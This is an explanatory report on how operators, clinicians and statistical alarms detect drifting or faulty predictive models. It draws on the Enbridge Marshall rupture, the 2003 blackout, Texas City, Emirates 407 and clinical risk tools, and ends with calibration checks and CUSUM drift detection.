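The pipe burst at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes what the control room saw. Several pressure alarms appeared within seconds, and a 5-minute alarm from the model followed by 18:03. An analyst who specialized in the model said column separation was the cause. The alarm then disappeared because the model's alarms clear when the oil stops flowing. The operators took this to mean the problem had gone away, although the pressure at the Marshall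 pumping station stayed at zero.

The next shift took over that evening. Its operator and one of its supervisors later said nobody had told them about the alarm. When the operator restarted the pipeline at 04:04, a new 5-minute alarm appeared within eight minutes, and a second analyst also blamed column separation.

This analyst then found an error in the model. Workers had closed valves at another pumping station for an inspection, and the model was using pressure readings that no longer represented the pipeline. The analyst corrected the readings, but the error may have produced extra signs of column separation, and it made the alarms less credible even though they correctly indicated that oil was missing.

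The staff kept pumping for about an hour to fill the supposed bubble. The operator reported that about 396,000 gallons an hour were flowing into the line, but the terminal at the other end had received only 71,062 gallons. Enbridge's procedure was to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak. If the flow had been steady, more than 80% of the oil was missing. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or "I'm leaking".

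Before the second restart, a supervisor asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst said it was false because the model was unreliable during column separation. The staff pumped for another half hour, and more alarms followed. During the two restarts, they pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill.

### Why the wrong explanation lasted

A burst pipe also leaves a space where oil should be, which the model can show as column separation. The company's instructions described the model as unreliable when it showed column separation, so a real rupture could give staff a reason to dismiss the alarm it had caused.

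The analysts' explanation also fitted their experience. In 2010, they received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about alarms per shift. One analyst said column separation accounted for three in five calls. Pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*.

Doubting the first alarm was reasonable at those odds, but more evidence arrived overnight. Suppose a rupture is 20 times as likely as a vapour bubble to let so little oil reach the terminal, and bubbles are ten times rarer on flat ground than where most of them form. The odds of a rupture then rise from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about two in three. These factors are invented, but both kinds of evidence were available. The land near Marshall was almost flat, and the NTSB found that none of the earlier column separations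 reported on this pipeline had occurred near there.

The staff did not combine the evidence this way. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, because supervisors deferred to the person who understood the model. But the analyst's instructions left the operator to decide whether to restart the line. Some operators and supervisors had not learned to use the model's displays. An expert who knows why a model fails may be a poor judge of whether it has failed this time, especially if nobody else checks the pressures and flows independently.

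Shift changes both helped and hindered detection of the leak. The second shift lost information about the first alarm, but an operator on the third shift questioned the missing oil and looked back at the pressure records. He saw the sudden drop at Marshall and told his supervisor. The supervisors asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager thought it unnecessary because nobody in the area had phoned to report a leak, and approved a third restart.

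People in the area had been calling emergency services about a strong smell since 21:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for a gas leak and found none. At 11:17, a gas company worker called Enbridge to report oil in a creek, and the control room began closing valves within minutes. By October 2011, the estimated clean-up cost was $767 million.

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991. Its control room staff attributed the signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut down a line if they couldn't explain an abnormality within ten minutes. At Marshall, column separation counted as an explanation, and a supervisor used a draft procedure that allowed more time to fill the line.

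In *Pipeline Safety* (2014), PHMSA, the U.S. pipeline regulator, encouraged companies to check that their leak detection works during changes in operation and to consider training control-room staff as teams.

The Marshall rupture was sudden and the model raised repeated alarms, so the operators had more help than the reactor's operator would get from a slowly growing gap between predicted and measured values. Their difficulty was in identifying the cause of the alarms.

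### A grid model with outdated inputs

The power-grid model in the 2003 blackout is closer to a degraded prediction, because the error was in the model rather than the measurements. It was a *state estimator*, a program that estimates voltages and power flows from measurements and a model of the network. If a line has failed but the network model still lists it as in service, the estimated flows can't match the measured ones.

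The estimator belonged to MISO, which coordinated the reliability of the grid in part of the U.S. Midwest. Other software used its results to test what would happen if another line or power station failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives the following sequence for the afternoon of 14 August 2003:

- **12:15.** The estimator's result differed from the measurements by more than the acceptable error. A line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had yet linked its status to the model automatically.
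- **13:00.** An analyst corrected the line's status and got a good result. He had switched off the estimator's automatic five-minute runs while looking for the fault, and he forgot to switch them on again before going to lunch.
- **14:02.** Another line, Stuart-Atlanta in Ohio, touched a tree and failed. Its status had no automatic link to the model either.
- **About 14:40.** Staff discovered that the estimator wasn't running and restarted it, but it again failed to match the measurements.
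- **15:09.** An engineer suspected the Stuart-Atlanta line. A MISO operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service, so he went on looking for a solution with the line included.
- **15:29.** The operator phoned the neighbouring grid coordinator and learned that the line had failed. With the correct status, the estimator worked.
- **16:04.** The software was fully back in automatic operation, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

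MISO's staff correctly blamed the model for the mismatch. Software that measured and reported the mismatch helped them find the first error within 45 minutes. They found the second 87 minutes after the line failed, through one phone call to someone with independent information. It took that long partly because the estimator had not been running and partly because the operator trusted an outdated belief about the line.

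The estimator's automatic runs were off for more than an hour and a half before anyone noticed. Like the failed autopilots in the simulator studies, the stopped estimator produced nothing that looked wrong. MISO still considered it under development, which may have made its absence seem less urgent.

The model's error had only an indirect effect on the blackout. The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line disabled the estimator, so MISO could not warn of the danger in the part of Ohio where the trouble grew. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the loss made no significant difference to power flows there.

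FirstEnergy, the utility serving that part of Ohio, also had a failure that went unnoticed in its control room. Its alarm software stopped shortly after 14:14. The computers kept collecting valid measurements, but nothing alerted the operators to changes. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised the system was not working properly, although the company's computer staff were already trying to repair it.

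At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy to say that a shared line had briefly failed. FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it. Its alarm software had failed, and the system had no alarm to warn operators of that, so they took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy. The investigators found that the operators used their outdated information to discount what others told them about the growing problems.

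The two MISO errors came from sudden real-world changes that nobody had entered into the model, and the grid software checked its own fit to the measurements. When a model only displays a prediction, the operator has to check it against the measurements.

### A take-off calculated for the wrong weight

A prediction can also be wrong because someone gave a sound model a wrong number. Before take-off, pilots enter the aircraft's weight into a computer, which calculates the engine thrust and speeds they need. On 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407 in Melbourne entered 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9.

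The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew did not notice the slow acceleration until they were near the end of the runway. The captain then applied full thrust. The tail struck the ground, but the aircraft took off and later landed safely.

With the same thrust, and ignoring drag, acceleration is inversely proportional to weight, so the aircraft should have accelerated at only about 263/363, or 72%, of the rate for the weight entered. The instruments showed the correct speed but no expected acceleration to compare it with, so the pilots could not see that the speed was rising too slowly. They had to judge acceleration by feel and by the view outside at night. Acceleration also varies a great deal between normal take-offs, because aircraft weights differ and crews often use less than full thrust.

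Airbus has since developed a take-off monitoring function for some of its aircraft. It compares the actual acceleration with the expected one and warns the crew if the difference is too large. The case for automating this comparison is strong because pilots have only seconds to make it and would otherwise have to estimate the acceleration.

### A tower that filled while its reading fell

A sensor was wrong in the lead-up to the Texas City refinery explosion on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a distillation tower about 170 feet tall pumped liquid in for more than three hours while none flowed out. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

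The level instrument covered only the bottom few feet of the tower, so its reading no longer followed the real level once the liquid rose above that range. The instrument worked by buoyancy, and its reading slowly fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. The operators saw a high but falling level while the real level climbed to roughly 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound.

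The screen didn't show a predicted level, but one could be calculated from the flows. If liquid enters a closed tower and none leaves, the level must rise. After its investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the control display for not making the imbalance between inflow and outflow clear. The operators would have had to find both flows and work out the accumulated difference themselves.

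A model of the tower's contents would have shown a growing gap as the prediction rose and the reading fell. The operators might still have trusted the instrument, especially if the model had been wrong before. At Marshall, a model calculated such a balance, and the staff rejected it. Of these cases, Texas City gives the strongest reason not to assume that every measured value is correct, but the pipeline and the airliner show that a strange reading can also be right.

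### Successes that nobody investigates

Official reports are a biased sample of what operators do, because investigators usually start work after something has gone badly wrong. British investigators published no report on the Virgin crew's correct diagnosis. It appears here mainly because the Air Transat investigators looked for similar events. They found at least 25 in-flight fuel leaks since 1994. Few had been investigated, and even fewer had been examined for the crew's part in the outcome.

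These numbers can't show how often pilots recognise a leak. Some leaks were minor, and others caused a fire, where the crew shut off the fuel in response to the fire warning and didn't need to diagnose the leak. The investigators did find that crews had difficulty when a leak produced no caution or warning. Those cases are more like a model that degrades silently, but here too the investigators' records overrepresent serious events relative to small ones that a crew dealt with quickly.

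Routine failures can look quite different from accidents. Lees found that chemical-plant operators detected most faulty instruments themselves, a finding that covers many ordinary failures that never become accidents. It may still leave out slow drifts, because undetected faults can't be recorded.

Enbridge's figure of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per shift amounts to roughly 1,200 to 3,100 calls a year, with two 12-hour shifts a day. Most of the analysts' explanations were presumably right, since pipelines seldom burst. But a control room that dismissed every alarm would also have been right nearly every time, so a long run of correct dismissals is weak evidence that its staff can recognise a leak.

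## Who noticed when clinical prediction tools got worse?

In the best-documented case, nurses noticed a change within about a month because a model had begun to interrupt them far more often. Analysts found the other declines by comparing stored predictions with patients' later outcomes, and they usually published their findings years after the decline began. Clinicians in these cases could not compare a prediction with a measured value at the time, because the event it concerned had not happened yet.

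### A prediction that changes its own outcome

A clinical tool usually predicts an event, such as a patient's death within 180 days, so nobody can check a prediction made on 1 March until the end of August.

One patient's outcome reveals very little about whether a tool's predictions have drifted. If the tool gives someone a 20% risk of falling ill, neither outcome contradicts it, so the gap between prediction and measurement can be measured only across groups. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the number who fall ill typically varies by about four in either direction through chance alone. If the real risk fell to 15%, a clinician would have to follow about 250 such patients before the difference reached two standard deviations.

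Treatment makes the gap ambiguous as well as late. Suppose a tool predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, staff treat them all, and 10% fall ill. Let *r* be the risk without treatment, *m* the model's error and *e* the fraction of cases that treatment prevents. The prediction is *r* + *m* and the observed rate is *r*(1 − *e*), so

gap = *m* + *re*.

The gap is 10 percentage points, and at least three explanations fit it:

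| Explanation | Risk without treatment | Cases that treatment prevents | Patients who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool overpredicts | 10% | None | 10% |
| The treatment works | 20% | Half | 10% |
| Some of both | 15% | A third | 10% |

A reactor operator who added cooling whenever the model predicted overheating would have the same difficulty.

*Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes a COVID-19 tool for emergency departments. Among patients the tool rated high-risk, 6.7% died in the period before staff could see its ratings, compared with 2.9% afterwards. Staff may have treated these patients better because of the ratings, or the tool may have begun to give high-risk ratings to patients who were less sick. The overall death rate was similar in both periods, but high-risk patients made up only about a tenth of visits, so we can't tell from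 the overall rate which explanation is right.

Treatment can also make a wrong prediction look right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients. Doctors then offer them palliative instead of curative treatment, and the patients die as predicted. Because the predictions match the outcomes, comparing the two later will not reveal the mistake.

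Hospitals can avoid the problem for a while by running a model without showing its output to staff, so that its predictions can't influence treatment. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) suggests this for a model that is new to a clinical setting. Once staff see the predictions, the hospital can no longer compare them with outcomes that the predictions couldn't have influenced.

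### Too many sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients and alerts staff when a score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused these alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the researcher Karandeep Singh recalled that alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable".

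In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks since the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
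| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but the share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, leaving patients who were sicker on average. If the only change had been the loss of patients without alerts, the share would have been 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase must come from the 43% rise in total alerts.

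It is unclear whether those alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Singh and colleagues call them spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Singh and colleagues are more cautious. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that accurate alerts can overwhelm staff too. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who really were in danger.

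The nurses therefore noticed a change in the number of alerts, which is weaker evidence than if they had noticed model drift. They didn't need to know patients' outcomes to notice the change, because the alerts interrupted their work. The change was also fast. If the share of patients with alerts had doubled over three years instead of three weeks, staff might have got used to it.

### Prompts that never came

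A model at the University of Pennsylvania began flagging too few patients. It uses 159 variables from a cancer outpatient's record to estimate the risk that the patient will die within 180 days. Since January 2019, the health system has used it to prompt clinicians to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with patients whose estimated risk is 10% or more.

Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, examined 237,336 visits:

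| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the model missed | 41.0% | 57.5% |
| Visits flagged as high-risk | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Visits by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Visits with no preceding blood or other laboratory test | 17.7% | 24.1% |

The patients' ages, illnesses and overall death rate had barely changed, but there was a change in how often they came in and had tests. In the later period, the model's average risk estimate was 1.5% for visits without a preceding test and 14.0% for visits with one. Before the pandemic, a patient without recent tests was probably fairly well, but in 2020 such a patient might have been ill and staying at home.

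The rise in visits without any tests probably doesn't explain the whole 6.5-percentage-point fall in the share flagged. If the model flagged tested patients as often as before, that rise would have lowered the share by only about 2.7 points, even if the model never flagged anyone without tests. Telemedicine, or fewer tests among patients who still had some, may account for the rest.

The clinicians had little chance of noticing. In a trial of the prompts, described in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, they received weekly lists of high-risk patients and a text message on the morning of each of those patients' visits. No text message arrived for a patient the model missed, so a clinician who saw 20 patients in a day would have had about six flagged patients instead of seven. Staff are also less likely to complain about a missing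 message than about several unnecessary ones.

A "routine tech checkup" revealed the decline, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. The decline began in spring 2020, but the article does not date the checkup, so it is unclear how long the decline went unnoticed. The last outcomes in the study were known by the end of June 2021, and Parikh and colleagues posted their results in March 2022. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed to prompt hundreds of conversations that patients needed.

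KFF Health News reports that the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, but that figure seems to be the drop in the share of visits it flagged. The share of deaths it missed rose by 16.5 points, which is the more serious change for patients.

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), found a lasting fall in the number of patients identified as high-risk, but no marked loss in the model's ability to rank patients or in the overall accuracy of its percentages. An analyst who checked only the last two measures might have concluded that the tool was fine.

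### Right order, wrong percentages

A model is well *calibrated* if about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk later have the event. *Discrimination* is its ability to rank patients who will have the event above those who won't. A model can lose calibration while its discrimination stays the same, for instance if a disease becomes rarer and the model keeps predicting the old rate.

This kind of drift is difficult to see at the bedside. A clinician can often tell that flagged patients look sicker than the others, but this confirms only that the tool ranks patients correctly. To notice that the predicted event now occurs in only 12% of patients given a 20% risk, the clinician would have to count outcomes.

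Researchers have found such losses in old records. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven acute kidney injury models, in which discrimination remained stable while calibration worsened. Challen and colleagues, apparently describing the same research, report that false positives increased as kidney injuries became rarer. Guan and colleagues also describe five cardiac surgery risk models whose performance deteriorated on British data from 2012 to 2019. Because these tests used stored data, they show how the models' performance changed over time but not whether a clinician would have noticed.

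Every week, the U.S. Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to rank more than five million veterans by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and looked at the top tenth. Of the veterans in that group, 18.3% had one of these outcomes after the 2016 scores and 14.3% after the 2020 scores, which meant 18,288 more false positives. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The figure then fell to 15.7% for the 2019 scores, whose outcomes they measured in March 2020, as the pandemic was beginning. The period they treat as the pandemic, from the 2019 to the 2020 scores, accounts for only 1.4 of the 4 percentage points and 7,122 of the extra false positives.

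Most of this decline probably happened because the outcomes became rarer, not because the model got worse at ranking people. The share of all veterans who had an outcome fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. That alone would have lowered the 18.3% figure to about 14.5% if the top tenth had still contained the same share of those veterans. The top tenth contained roughly 48% of them in each year.

Staff could hardly have noticed the change. The score ranks veterans, so the top tenth is always the same size and the number of alerts did not surge or drop. Among 100 high-scoring veterans, the expected number who would go into hospital or die was 14 instead of 18, and chance alone moves that number by almost four. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023, nearly two years after the last outcomes they studied, and published it in August 2025.

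### Four tools that declined gradually

The pandemic changed conditions suddenly in Michigan and Pennsylvania. By contrast, in *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four tools for 18 to 24 months of routine use at one healthcare organisation and found a gradual decline in performance. One of the tools estimates a patient's risk from CT and MR images. Nobody altered the models or their alert thresholds during the study.

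In the table, discrimination is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who has the event above one who doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. The calibration slope should be 1. A slope of 0.7 means the predictions are too extreme. If the tool puts one patient's odds at ten times another's, the real ratio is about five.

| Tool | Discrimination before use | Discrimination after month six | Slope before use | Slope after month six | Usual delay of the outcome |
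|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk from CT and MR images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

The calibration of the ward and sepsis tools worsened before their discrimination changed much. In the first six months, their calibration slopes dropped below 0.9, while their discrimination fell by only 0.01. The imaging tool lost the most discrimination, and its decline was most closely associated with changes in which inputs were available.

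For the ward and sepsis tools, Kopanitsa also had data on how staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, which is an indirect measure of whether they reacted to the drift. These responses had no clear relation to the loss of calibration, whereas missing input data had a fairly strong one. This is weak evidence because staff may override an alert for many reasons, but it gives no sign that they were adjusting to the drift.

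Kopanitsa, the sole author, does not identify the tools, so outsiders can't check the results. The study looked back at stored data and does not report whether any clinician had complained. Other hospitals may have similar declines that nobody has looked for. Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions don't routinely monitor their tools.

### What clinicians can recognise at the bedside

Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report when a model's predictions no longer fit their own clinical judgement. They also ask them to consider whether anything in their practice is unusual or has recently changed. Their checklist divides such changes into three groups:

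- **Technology.** A laboratory adopts a more sensitive test, or a hospital changes the codes it uses for diagnoses.
- **Population and setting.** A city hospital takes over rural practices, a new treatment lowers patients' risk, or a new disease appears.
- **Behaviour.** Doctors document a diagnosis more often because insurers pay more for it, or patients with few symptoms seek tests after a celebrity falls ill.

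Under the checklist, a hospital committee measures accuracy and calibration, while clinicians are expected to flag models that have begun to overpredict or underpredict systematically. That is hard for clinicians to spot because they see a few patients at a time and learn the outcomes late. Their own judgement is also an imperfect check on the model, since clinicians in experiments often abandoned a correct answer when a computer disagreed.

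Clinicians are better placed to notice the causes of drift. The oncologists in Pennsylvania knew in spring 2020 that many appointments had moved to video and that patients were having fewer tests. They could have suspected that the model's estimates were off months before the first 180-day outcomes arrived if they had known how much those estimates depended on recent laboratory results, but few people who receive a text message about a patient will know that.

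The checklist is expert advice, and Finlayson and colleagues did not test whether clinicians who use it find problems sooner. Their one detailed example of someone recognizing a problem comes from Michigan, where the problem was unusually easy to notice.

### When a supplier changes the tool

A company's update can also change how a model behaves without clinicians knowing about it. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a hospital's record system can change the definition of a variable that a model uses. Suppose a field switches from a patient's highest temperature of the day to the latest one. A sepsis model would often receive lower temperatures for the same patients and might miss some cases, even though the model had not changed and every temperature on the screen was correct.

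Tools built on a language model have a further weakness, because another company often runs the model and can replace it. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists unannounced updates by such a provider as a type of model drift. Of the 36 publicly documented AI failures it collects, 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. These cases come from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts in many fields, so they don't show how common unannounced updates are in hospitals.

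The size of the effect is hard to measure. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 a radiology training exam and repeated the questions several months later. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The test did not involve a tool in clinical use, and a different answer is not necessarily worse.

A language model's answers can also vary without any update. Sandy Aronson, a technology executive at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, told KFF Health News that a tool for finding research on genetic variants gave different results when the team asked it the same question several times within a short period. Before attributing the changed exam answers to an update, researchers would need to know how many answers change when someone asks the same questions twice in one afternoon.

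## Can training, routine checks or automatic alarms catch what people miss?

Automatic alarms can detect a slow drift earlier than most people would, as long as the alarms receive measured values to compare with the predictions. Training and routine checks also help, but mainly with the kinds of failure that people have practised handling or checked for. None of the human experiments described here used a slowly drifting prediction.

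### Training with real failures

Warning people that a system can fail does little to stop them from acting on its errors. Lyell and colleagues told the students in their prescribing experiment that the alerts were occasionally wrong, but the students still followed most of the false ones.

Experiencing a failure works better. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 engineering students on the space-capsule simulation, in which an aid raises an alarm at each fault and names the cause. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it caught all ten faults for about half the students. For the rest, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the researchers made sure afterwards that these students knew which faults they had missed.

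All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, did not respond to the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| | Students who had only heard the warning | Students who had seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Values opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |

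Being caught out once during the test seems to have taught the first group about as much as the training had taught the second. But when the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, most of the students followed it, about equally in both groups. They had learned not to rely on the aid to report every fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them watch more closely when the aid was silent.

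Seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis can make people less likely to follow the next one. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen an early wrong diagnosis. Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came in between made no significant difference. Two years earlier, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* had concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is still true if "prevent" means eliminate, but the later experiment shows that seeing the aid fail early can greatly reduce the bias.

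A drifting reactor model shows a wrong number and raises no alarm, so operators would need training on both failures. That training should probably come early. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. It is unclear how long the benefit of training lasts. These experiments measured it over a few hours, and an operator may wait years for the first real drift.

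### Answering before the model does

Clinicians can record their own answer before they see the model's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's suggestions straight away, while the other eight had to answer first and could then revise their answers.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's suggestions followed them less often. They reported 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% for radiologists who saw the suggestions immediately. They revised only 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI, and they took no longer than the other group.

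Following the AI less was not always an improvement. For findings on which experts usually agree, the accuracy was:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's suggestions immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

On these figures, answering first would help overall only if the AI was right in fewer than two cases in three, and in this experiment it was right in 94% of findings. The differences are too small and uncertain to give an exact threshold, but they suggest that answering first hurts slightly while a model is good and helps once it has become much worse. A review of such designs in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the same trade-off. People who decide first follow fewer wrong recommendations, but experts also make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

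Having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's need not lose much of the AI's benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses over conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Recording people's answers before the model can influence them has another advantage that these studies did not test. A hospital could search those answers for growing disagreement with the model. In the reactor, this would work only for large errors. If an operator's own temperature estimates are typically off by 5 °C, a 3 °C drift would take about 11 estimates to stand out.

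### How many cases does a scheduled check need?

A scheduled comparison doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. It has to use a measurement that the model does not, and it has to cover enough cases. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives how many for predictions that are either right or wrong. Suppose a model used to be right with probability *p*₀ and is now right with probability *p*₁. A check of *n* independent cases that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will detect the drop at least 80% of the time only if

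*p*₀ − *p*₁ ≥ (1.64 *σ*₀ + 0.84 *σ*₁)/√*n*,

where *σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) measures how much single outcomes vary. For a model that used to be right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Outcomes in each check | Smallest drop detected by a single check | Smallest drop if the check is repeated 67 times |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 120 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 360 | 5 points | 9 points |

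The figures in the last column are higher because each repeated check is another chance of a false alarm, so every check has to be stricter. A clinic that reviews 20 cases a month would therefore miss most of the declines in the clinical tools described earlier. Temperatures are much more informative than right-or-wrong answers and, by the same reasoning, the average of 20 gaps between predicted and measured temperature is enough to detect an error of about 0.6 °C.

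People can also carry out a check without taking in the result, as some students did in Manzey and colleagues' study. Having operators record the difference between the predicted and measured values on the log sheet, instead of a tick, would at least make them subtract one from the other.

*Planted faults* test whether operators would notice a drift. A supervisor could add 0.1 °C a day to the displayed prediction, on a screen that doesn't feed the control system, and record when someone reports it. The missed faults in the process-control simulations suggest that operators would watch more closely after such a test, at least for that kind of fault.

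Testing operators with a few planted faults gives little evidence of how often they miss real ones. If they catch all *n* planted faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence, which is 22% for 12 faults. Operators might also adjust the reactor in response to a planted fault, or later dismiss a real drift as another exercise.

### A running total with an alarm

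The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, applies the running total from Gai's model of the observer to the reactor's daily gap, here with an allowance of 0.5 °C:

new total = old total + gap − 0.5 °C (or zero, if the result is negative)

It signals when this total, or a second one for downward drift, reaches 5 °C. If the prediction drifts upwards by 0.1 °C a day and we ignore noise, the total grows like this:

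| Day | Gap (°C) | Added that day (°C) | Running total (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 (signal) |

Without noise, an alarm with a fixed limit of 3 °C would signal on day 30. Noise reduces the fixed limit's disadvantage, because a chance high reading can cross the limit early. With the reactor's usual noise of 1 °C, the running total has a 50% chance of signalling by day 13, and the fixed limit has a 50% chance by day 19.

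The pair of running totals also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 465 days when the model hasn't drifted, compared with one every 370 days for the fixed limit.

These rates assume that the gaps average zero and that each day's noise is independent. If the prediction has always been 0.5 °C too high for some harmless reason, the allowance only just cancels that offset, and the alarm goes off about every 38 days, so engineers need to subtract the model's usual offset first.

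A bias update can disable the test. With the daily update described earlier, the gap levels off at 0.2 °C, which is below the allowance, so the total does not tend to grow. The test should instead use the gap between the measurement and the uncorrected prediction, though someone still has to find the cause of any drift it detects.

### When most alarms are false

Even one false alarm every 465 days for each prediction adds up in a large plant, which may have hundreds of predictions. Suppose a plant has 200, and each model has a 20% chance of drifting in a given year, which makes 40 real drifts a year. The table assumes that each drift sets off one alarm.

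| Alarm rule | Day it signals, ignoring noise | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gap above 3 °C | 30 | 197 | 17% |
| Running total reaches 4 °C | 14 | 435 | 8% |
| Running total reaches 5 °C | 15 | 157 | 20% |
| Running total reaches 7 °C | 17 | 21 | 66% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 °C delays the signal by two days but removes most of the false alarms. The change is worthwhile for a slow drift, where two days matter little.

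Operators can have good reasons to ignore alarms that are usually false. If looking into an alarm takes two hours and ignoring a real drift wastes 20 hours of work, investigating saves time only if more than one alarm in ten is real. With the threshold at 4 °C, an operator who ignored every alarm would save time on average but miss every drift. A presentation published by the National Academies calls this the "cry wolf" effect and notes that people who trust automation too little may ignore it or turn it off. Enbridge's staff had learned to expect false alarms, and they explained away the alarms that followed the rupture at Marshall.

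Operators can also rely too much on a quiet alarm. Bahner and colleagues distinguish *compliance*, which means acting when a warning appears, from *reliance*, which means taking no precautions when none appears. False alarms seem mainly to reduce compliance and missed faults to reduce reliance, although researchers disagree about how separate the two are. An operator whose drift alarm has been silent for a year may stop comparing the temperatures, much as most of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. A plant that installs a drift alarm therefore also has to test that the alarm still works.

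### Detectors that never see the answer

The running total works because the thermometer supplies a measured value every day. Many models have no such regular measurement to check against, so a hospital can track only their outputs until outcomes arrive. Guan and colleagues suggest watching how confident a model is, how often it predicts each category and how stable its answers are.

A simple count of flagged visits would have shown that something had changed with the cancer model in Pennsylvania, although not that the model was missing more deaths. But a model can also become much less accurate while its outputs look as good as before.

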